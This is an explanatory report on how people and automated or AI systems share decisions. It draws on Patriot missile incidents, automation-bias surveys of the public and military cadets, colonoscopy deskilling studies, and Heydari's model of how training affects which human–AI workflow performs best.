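A computer that identified all nine missiles and misclassified only one flight in 10,000 as a missile would have a specificity of 99.99%. Over 41,000 flights, it would still raise about four false alarms, so about four of its 13 missile warnings (31%) would be about friendly aircraft.

In the war itself, Patriot fired on nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so two of its 11 engagements (18%) were mistakes. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) gives a figure of 25%, or three out of 12, because it also counts an incident in which a US F-16 fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it. Patriot did not fire in that incident.

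The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust its software. That design suits a heavy missile attack, but in this war nearly everything in the sky was friendly. The Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. It also found that encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

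### Approval and veto

Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator approves the engagement, and in automatic mode, it fires unless an operator vetoes it.

| What the operator does | Act only if approved | Act unless vetoed |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the classification in time | Fires | Fires |
| Rejects the classification in time | Does not fire | Does not fire |
| Is late, uncertain or absent | Does not fire | Fires |

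An operator who always decides correctly and in time would get the same results in both modes, but the results differ when she runs out of time.

**Example: 100 missile warnings**

Suppose a crew decides in time on 80% of warnings and is always right when it does. The other 20% get no decision.

| What the 100 warnings are about | Missiles not engaged under approval | Friendly aircraft shot down under veto |
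|---|---|---|
| 90 missiles and 10 friendly aircraft | 18 | 2 |
| 10 missiles and 90 friendly aircraft | 2 | 18 |

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the same crew is safer with a veto in the first situation and an approval rule in the second.

A veto protects people only if the operator is prepared to use it. Hawley argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic. A system that requires the operator's approval is also fully automatic in practice if the operator approves everything the computer proposes.

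### An approval step that failed

After the Tornado incident, commanders tried to add a human check before Patriot fired. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby. Someone then had to return a launcher to ready status before the system could fire, which worked like an approval step.

About a week later, interference between radars made Patriot report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare them. But the system was in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

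The officer had either forgotten or never known that his order would have this effect. An approval step is unreliable if the person taking it doesn't realise they are approving anything. A separate command used only for firing would have been harder to confuse with preparation.

An operator can also abort a Patriot missile in flight. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer for not doing so. Hawley argues that this was unfair because the board knew how the incident had ended and the crews had acted as the Army had trained them to.

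### When waiting costs lives

After the second shootdown, the US Air Force allowed Patriot units to fire only with its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley says that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get that authorisation, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more ballistic missiles came, so the rule was never tested.

Crews have even less time per missile when many arrive together. If ten missiles arrive at once and leave one minute for a decision, a crew that needs 20 seconds to check each one can check only three. Patriot would not fire at the other seven if it needed the crew's approval, but it would engage all seven if it were set to fire unless the crew vetoed.

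In 1991, the US Patriot air-defence system failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile that hit a US barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. Ding reports that a timing error in the software caused the failure, but approving an interception too late could have the same result.

Let p be the probability that a warning is real when the crew has made no decision. M is the harm from missing a real missile and F is the harm from firing on a friendly aircraft. Firing by default causes less expected harm if

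p × M > (1 − p) × F.

When the crew can't resolve a warning in time, the best default depends on who else is in the sky and on p, the probability that the warning is a real missile. If a missed missile would kill 28 people and a mistaken shot would kill two, firing by default leads to fewer expected deaths whenever p is above about 7%. If the mistaken shot would hit an airliner with 290 people on board, p would have to be above about 91%. The computer's average accuracy could be a poor guide to p, because the warnings the crew can't resolve in time may be the most ambiguous.

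The figure of 290 comes from a real case in which people decided to fire. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 about four minutes after it appeared on radar. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes this as under-reliance, saying that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew rejected its answer. Ding puts more blame on the display, which did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare altitude readings taken at different times. If Ding is right, a clearer display would have helped more than greater trust in the system.

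### Training and design

Patriot crews spend most of their time watching a system that needs no intervention. Hawley quotes a US general who described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". *Not by Widgets Alone*, in Armed Forces Journal, reports that the same general worried about "unwarranted trust in automation". Hawley argues that people are bad at staying alert for that long and then quickly working out what is happening.

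The Army later taught crews to question Patriot's classifications and added incidents like those of 2003 to their training. But Hawley reports that by 2017 the Army had not made training much longer, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

Ding traces the problem back to Patriot's development, when the developers put off most testing with operators until the system was nearly complete and it was too late to change the basic design. More training can help a crew question a warning, but it would not have given the crew in Kuwait the view of the airspace they lacked.

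### Identifying aircraft in ten seconds

Experiments can test how people use advice under time pressure without putting anyone in danger. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the US, China and Russia. Participants had to use features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's.

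After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with either ten or seven seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received advice that the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether its source was well tested or still in testing.

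People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice:

| Background in AI | Switched at the lowest level | Switched at the peak | Switched at the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

These are estimates from a statistical model. Horowitz and Kahn interpret them as showing that people who know a little about AI tend to trust it too much, and that those who know more are better at judging when to rely on it. The estimates for the highest levels are based on few people, as only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly.

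Some of the advice was right, so switching also did not always mean over-reliance. Better evidence comes from participants who had done poorly in practice. As their background in AI increased, the share of their switches that corrected a mistake rather than creating one rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

Horowitz and Kahn argue that a public survey is relevant because junior personnel would do this kind of work and the task was simple enough for anyone to learn. The survey can show how a person's background affects their use of advice when time is short, but not how often a trained crew would fire by mistake. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than guessing. They also worked alone, risked no one's life and gave their own answer before seeing the advice, whereas the Patriot crew saw the computer's classification first.

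### Cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main results cover the easier rounds with AI advice:

| Share of rounds | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
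| Did not follow correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores. Cadets switched more often when the source was well tested (8.5%) than when it was still in testing (4.6%), while the public's rate hardly differed between the two.

The second row of the table probably exaggerates under-reliance. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the cadets' results cover 516 rounds, which is close to the total number of easier rounds in which they would have received any AI advice (about 520, for 236 cadets with five easier rounds each). The public's total also matches the number expected if every easier round with AI advice was counted. If so, many participants who "did not follow"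 correct advice had no reason to switch because their first answer was already right.

The comparison suggests that military education may reduce over-reliance, but it can't establish this. Cadets differed from the public in many ways, including their practice scores (77% compared with 52%), and took the survey about three years later, when AI tools were more familiar. They were also students, not working air-defence crews. Training may not be enough even for experienced operators. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, reports that interface design contributes to over-reliance even among highly trained pilots.

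### Disputed claims from recent wars

The cadet study measured how people responded to wrong advice, but not how long they needed to check it. Claims about review times in recent wars are harder to verify. Early reports about Lavender, a system Israel's military used to help generate targeting recommendations in Gaza, suggested that people had only seconds to review each one. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably wrong, and say that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. They did not measure review times, so the claim remains disputed.

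Claims about the US military's Maven Smart System, which helps identify targets, mostly concern speed and staffing. Kahn and colleagues cite a report that a US Army unit using the system needed 20 people to match the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. They also cite reports that, in the 2026 war against Iran, the system gave commanders information in minutes that had previously taken hours or days. Neither claim shows how long people spent checking a target or how many wrong targets they rejected.

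## How each arrangement changes human skill over time

The arrangement that performs best today can weaken the skills of the people who have to catch its errors later, a loss researchers call deskilling. A Patriot crew that almost never overrules the computer gets almost no practice at doing so. A physician who spends her days approving AI drafts may get little practice at making a diagnosis herself. In *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Lenharo (2026) reports a US survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about deskilling.

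**Example: the same reviewer three years later**

In a hypothetical case, an AI drafts 1,000 diagnoses and gets 50 wrong. A physician who still diagnoses many patients herself corrects 30 of the errors but makes five correct diagnoses wrong, which leaves 25 errors. After three years of only reviewing the AI's drafts, she corrects only 10 of the 50 errors and still makes five correct diagnoses wrong, which leaves 45. A new scanner then doubles the AI's errors to 100. She would have left 45 errors at her old correction rate, but now she leaves 85.

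These numbers are hypothetical. Each arrangement gives people practice in different parts of the work:

| Arrangement | What people keep practising | What they may practise less |
|---|---|---|
| Advice before the person's own answer | Weighing a suggestion against the evidence | Forming an answer from the evidence alone |
| Human review | Checking and editing | Drafting a decision |
| AI review | Making the whole decision | Checking their own work |
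| Co-generation | Developing and choosing options | Starting a list, if the AI goes first |
| Delegation | The cases they still receive | The cases the AI handles |

The table follows from how each arrangement divides the work. To find out whether less practice reduces people's skill, researchers have to test them without AI.

### Colonoscopies before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist examines the lining of the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of her performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which she finds at least one.

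*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. The endoscopists averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Between 25 November and 14 December 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. From then on, the AI was on or off depending on the date of the procedure.

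The researchers compared procedures done without AI in roughly the three months before and after its introduction. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction, to allow for the time endoscopists needed to get used to the system.

| Procedures without AI | Before | After | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one adenoma found | 226 of 795 (28.4%) | 145 of 648 (22.4%) | −6.0 points (−10.5 to −1.6) |
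| Adenomas per procedure | 0.54 | 0.43 | −0.11 (−0.24 to 0.01) |
| Advanced adenomas per procedure | 0.062 | 0.063 | +0.002 (−0.03 to 0.03) |

The fall in the detection rate was statistically significant. After adjustment for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower in the second period (odds ratio 0.69, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.89). The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, hardly changed. But these are rare, and the interval includes a change of almost half in either direction.

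### Why the comparison can't settle the cause

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres accepted more patients from their waiting lists. The study included 795 procedures in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI.

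Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who suggests the heavier workload could have left endoscopists tired or short of time. The workload may have increased less than these figures suggest, because they cover diagnostic procedures and the suspension had freed time that the centres previously spent on screening. Osmani also doubts that such experienced endoscopists could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits.

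The patients' median age also fell from 62 to 59, which would lower the detection rate, while the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which would raise it. The researchers adjusted for both, but they divided age into only two groups, and the reason for the procedure was unknown for 37% of patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests seasonal variation as another possible cause.

Regression towards the mean may also explain part of the 12.1-point fall at the centre with the highest initial rate (39.7%).

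**Example: centres that never had AI**

Suppose the detection rate at similar centres without AI fell from 28% to 25% over the same months. Changes in season, patients or workload would then probably explain about three points of the six-point fall, and AI might explain the other three. If the rate instead stayed at 28%, AI would be a much more likely cause of the whole fall.

The Polish study had no such centres. A large US study did, although it examined detection with AI. Calafiore (2026) reports in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* that the study compared 42 veterans' facilities that had received AI with 97 control facilities, and found that AI raised detection among endoscopists of all skill levels. The same design could test how endoscopists at both kinds of facility perform without AI.

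Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, argue instead that endoscopists may be reallocating their skill, for instance by watching less closely for growths and taking more care to expose the whole lining of the bowel. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent or wrong.

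Another letter, by Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, concerns sessile serrated lesions, which are growths that look different from ordinary adenomas. The study didn't count them. Budzyń and colleagues agreed in their reply that including them might show a larger decline, and described their study as a way to generate hypotheses.

Losing a skill isn't always a problem. In Rosenbluth's *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, the physician Robert Wachter points out that the stethoscope made older methods of examination obsolete without doing harm. The gastroenterologist Omer Ahmad replies that AI is different because it needs long-term human supervision to catch any changes in its performance as the world around it changes.

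### When the baseline weakens

The Polish endoscopists found an adenoma in 25.3% of procedures when they used the AI. This is 2.9 percentage points higher than their rate without AI in the same period, but 3.1 points lower than their rate before the centres had AI. By a rough calculation, chance could explain the first difference, and the second was not significant after adjustment.

If deskilling is real, it could make AI look more useful than it is. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that in earlier randomised trials, endoscopists may have done worse than usual in procedures without AI because they were using AI in others.

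Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, illustrates the problem with invented scores:

| Score | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI | 90 | 85 |
| Person alone | 80 | 70 |
| AI alone | 75 | 75 |
| Gain over the person alone | 10 | 15 |
| Gain over the better of the two | 10 | 10 |

AI's benefit to the person seems to grow by half, even though the results get worse. A hospital that tracked only the benefit would miss the decline, so it also needs to track the scores.

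### Later studies of unaided detection

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed one Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023, with AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. It reports that detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. Endoscopists who started with high detection rates maintained them, and those who started with low rates showed no significant change.

A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that endoscopists at that centre also found more large adenomas, and more than twice as many invasive cancers, in the procedures without AI. The letter suggests that AI may distract endoscopists with trivial growths. Alternatively, the two groups of patients may have differed in ways the matching didn't capture, since an invasive cancer is usually harder to overlook than a small adenoma.

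*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested how endoscopists performed after the AI was removed. Thirteen endoscopists in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, always in the same order. The researchers counted the procedures in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) and judged it to be 5 mm or larger.

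| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced group while they were using it. After its removal, neither group differed significantly from its own starting point. The less experienced group's apparent lasting gain, to 36.3%, may reflect its older patients in the last phase, since the odds ratio after adjustment was only 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34).

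The study doesn't rule out a moderate loss, because that interval corresponds to a detection rate of about 27% to 39%, compared with 31.9% at the start. Three of the seven less experienced endoscopists performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. They had also gained more than a year of ordinary experience by then, which could have hidden some deskilling.

The Polish and Norwegian results don't necessarily conflict. The Polish endoscopists worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once the AI is removed.

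Heydari explains that as an AI becomes more reliable, each check catches fewer errors, so people have less reason to check carefully even if they still know how. A decline in checking for this reason would suggest a loss of effort more than a loss of ability. Giving people more responsibility for errors might restore their effort, but restoring a lost ability requires practice or retraining. To tell the two apart, researchers could test people under conditions that motivate them to do their best.

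### The adaptive-complementarity model

Heydari uses "adaptive complementarity" for an approach to dividing work that takes account of how each choice changes the skills available later. One of his models shows why the best arrangement can depend on how people have trained:

1. There are 25 equally common types of case. The AI always solves 20 of them and never solves the other five, which are its blind spots. Its accuracy is therefore 80%.
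2. At the start, a person knows 10 of the types the AI can solve and one of its blind spots. She always solves the types she knows and never the others.
3. In AI-led work, the AI's answer becomes the decision. In independent work, she attempts the case before anyone combines her answer with the AI's, and the result is correct if either of them was right. Her effort costs as much as 0.06 of a correct answer per case.
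4. Each time she meets a type she doesn't know, she has a 50% chance of learning it. But AI-led work never teaches her a blind spot, because she doesn't attempt the case herself and receive a correction.
5. Training ends when she knows 17 of the 25 types, so that her accuracy alone is 68%.

If b is the number of blind spots she knows, the expected score for the next case is 0.80 with AI-led work and

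0.80 + b/25 − 0.06

with independent work. Independent work is better only if b/25 is more than 0.06, which means she has to know at least two blind spots.

Both kinds of training add six types to the 11 she knew at the start. AI-led training adds only types the AI already solves. Independent training draws the six at random from the 14 she didn't know, four of which are the AI's blind spots, so she learns an average of 6 × 4/14, or 1.7, additional blind spots.

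| Training | Types known that the AI solves | Blind spots known | Accuracy alone | Next case, AI-led | Next case, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-led | 16 | 1 | 68% | **0.800** | 0.780 |
| Independent | 14.3 | 2.7 | 68% | 0.800 | **0.849** |

After AI-led training, a person's independent work adds too little to justify the effort, so AI-led work is better. Independent work is better if she trained independently, because she then has more knowledge that the AI lacks, even though her accuracy alone is the same after either kind of training.

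A manager who tried independent work after years of AI-led work might conclude that people had little to contribute. In the model, this is true only because of how they trained. To detect the problem, the manager would have to test people on cases the AI gets wrong, because both scores on an ordinary test of unaided accuracy would be 68%.

### What the result depends on

These scores are calculated from assumptions, not measured in people. The model assumes that people never forget, so AI-led work doesn't erode the person's skill, but it also doesn't teach her the types that would make her useful.

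Reaching 17 types takes an average of 42 AI-led training cases or 27 independent ones, and the effort in the independent cases reduces the total number of correct answers by about 1.6. The comparison therefore shows that training can change which arrangement is best, but it doesn't show which kind of training is better overall.

Heydari varied the cost of effort, the speed of learning and how much AI-led work teaches about blind spots. When each kind of training lasted 30 cases, the ranking reversed in 23 of the 135 combinations. It never reverses if AI-led work teaches as much about blind spots as independent work does. If the person's knowledge has no value after the period ends, always using AI-led work beats always using independent work over 14 cases, but loses over 30 or 60.

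In the experiments on AI advice, people were poor at telling correct advice from wrong advice. The most generous assumption, that the right answer is always chosen when the person and the AI disagree, may therefore not hold. Suppose instead that combining their answers keeps only 60% of the person's correct answers on blind spots and loses 5% of the AI's correct answers. Independent work after independent training then scores about 0.765 by Heydari's formula for imperfect combination, which is worse than AI-led work.

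Her knowledge is also specific to one AI. If a new version were still 80% accurate but four of its five blind spots were now types the old AI could solve, the average advantage of independent training would disappear. An organisation that updates its AI would have to find out again what its staff can add.

### Independent work on flagged cases

In the model's third workflow, the person works independently on flagged cases, and the AI decides the rest. Before she starts work, the flag has to identify the cases the AI will get wrong. A flag for cases that merely look difficult would waste her effort on those the AI can solve and miss those it confidently gets wrong.

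Let s be the share of blind-spot cases that the flag detects and f the share of other cases that it flags by mistake. The expected score is

0.80 + s × b/25 − 0.06 × (0.2s + 0.8f).

The last term is the cost of her effort, which she now spends only on flagged cases.

| Blind spots flagged | Other cases flagged | Score after AI-led training | Score after independent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.790 | 0.824 |
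| 60% | 40% | 0.798 | 0.839 |
| 80% | 20% | **0.813** | **0.868** |
| 100% | 0% | **0.828** | **0.897** |

Bold marks the highest score among the three workflows after each kind of training. A weak flag doesn't change the earlier ranking, but a good one makes selective work the best choice after either kind of training. A good flag still helps more if she can solve the flagged cases.

The model assumes that producing the flag requires no resources, which may be unrealistic. An AI's own confidence would be an easy flag to produce, but it fails wherever the AI is confidently wrong. The confirmation tree calls in a second person when the first person and the AI disagree, but disagreement can't serve as this kind of flag because it appears only after the first person has done the work.

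### Can AI feedback teach?

AI review leaves the first decision to a person, so it could preserve or even improve that person's skill. Korom and colleagues' 2025 study tested AI Consult, a tool that checks clinical officers' entries at Penda Health. The share of AI-group visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35%. That first response was based on what officers had written before the AI commented, so the fall may mean that they had learned to avoid errors.

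There are other explanations. Officers may have learned to write fuller notes or enter every vital sign without getting better at diagnosis. Engineers also fixed the fault that had set off inappropriate pop-ups. Only officers who saw the alerts could trigger that fault, so fixing it could have lowered the rate in the AI group alone.

The AI marked the red entries, so the measure can't show whether officers improved on problems the AI doesn't recognise. In terms of Heydari's model, AI feedback could teach officers to solve the types of problem the AI already solves, but they would need another source of correction to learn the others.

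Officers also wrote every first draft knowing that the AI would check it. Researchers could test for changes in skill directly by hiding the alerts from some experienced users for a month and having a second clinician examine a sample of their patients. The tool can already run silently, so this would need little new software.

The Norwegian colonoscopy study did test endoscopists without AI and found no lasting gain. But its AI pointed out possible growths during the procedure instead of commenting on a finished decision, and the study had no randomised comparison group of endoscopists.

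Randomised experiments on other tasks suggest that the form of help matters:

- Heydari describes a field experiment by Bastani and others in which students practised with GPT-4. With an ordinary interface, they did better than a control group while they had the AI, but worse afterwards without it. A tutoring version that used guidance from teachers removed most of this later loss.
- Qazinform's *AI tools may weaken professional skills over time, studies suggest* describes an Anthropic experiment with 52 software engineers. Those who completed a coding task with an AI assistant scored an average of 50% on a follow-up quiz, compared with 67% for those who worked without one. They had particular difficulty finding and diagnosing errors, which is the skill they would need to review AI-written code.

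The first experiment tested unaided performance, and its tutoring version is the closest of these to AI feedback. The results for that version suggest that careful design can prevent most of the harm, but they don't suggest that students learned more than they would have without AI. Neither experiment followed professionals who had used AI review for years.

### Practice without AI

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule periods with the AI off, in routine work or in simulation, and measure performance with and without AI separately. The Polish centres already had days without AI, so if AI caused the decline there, those days alone didn't prevent it.

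Turning the AI off so that endoscopists can practice on real patients could also mean missing some growths. The less experienced endoscopists in Norway found a polyp of at least 5 mm in about eight more of every 100 procedures when the AI was on. Practicing in simulation would avoid this risk.

Random practice cases would also be an inefficient way to learn to catch the AI's errors. In Heydari's model, only one case in five is a blind spot, and a more accurate AI would leave fewer. A hospital could instead collect cases in which later tests proved the AI wrong, mix them with cases it got right, and have staff judge them all without seeing its answers. Staff would also get this practice during ordinary work if they judged cases before seeing the AI's answers, and their judgments would help the hospital find new cases for the collection. Separate first judgments also made the confirmation tree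 more accurate than advice.
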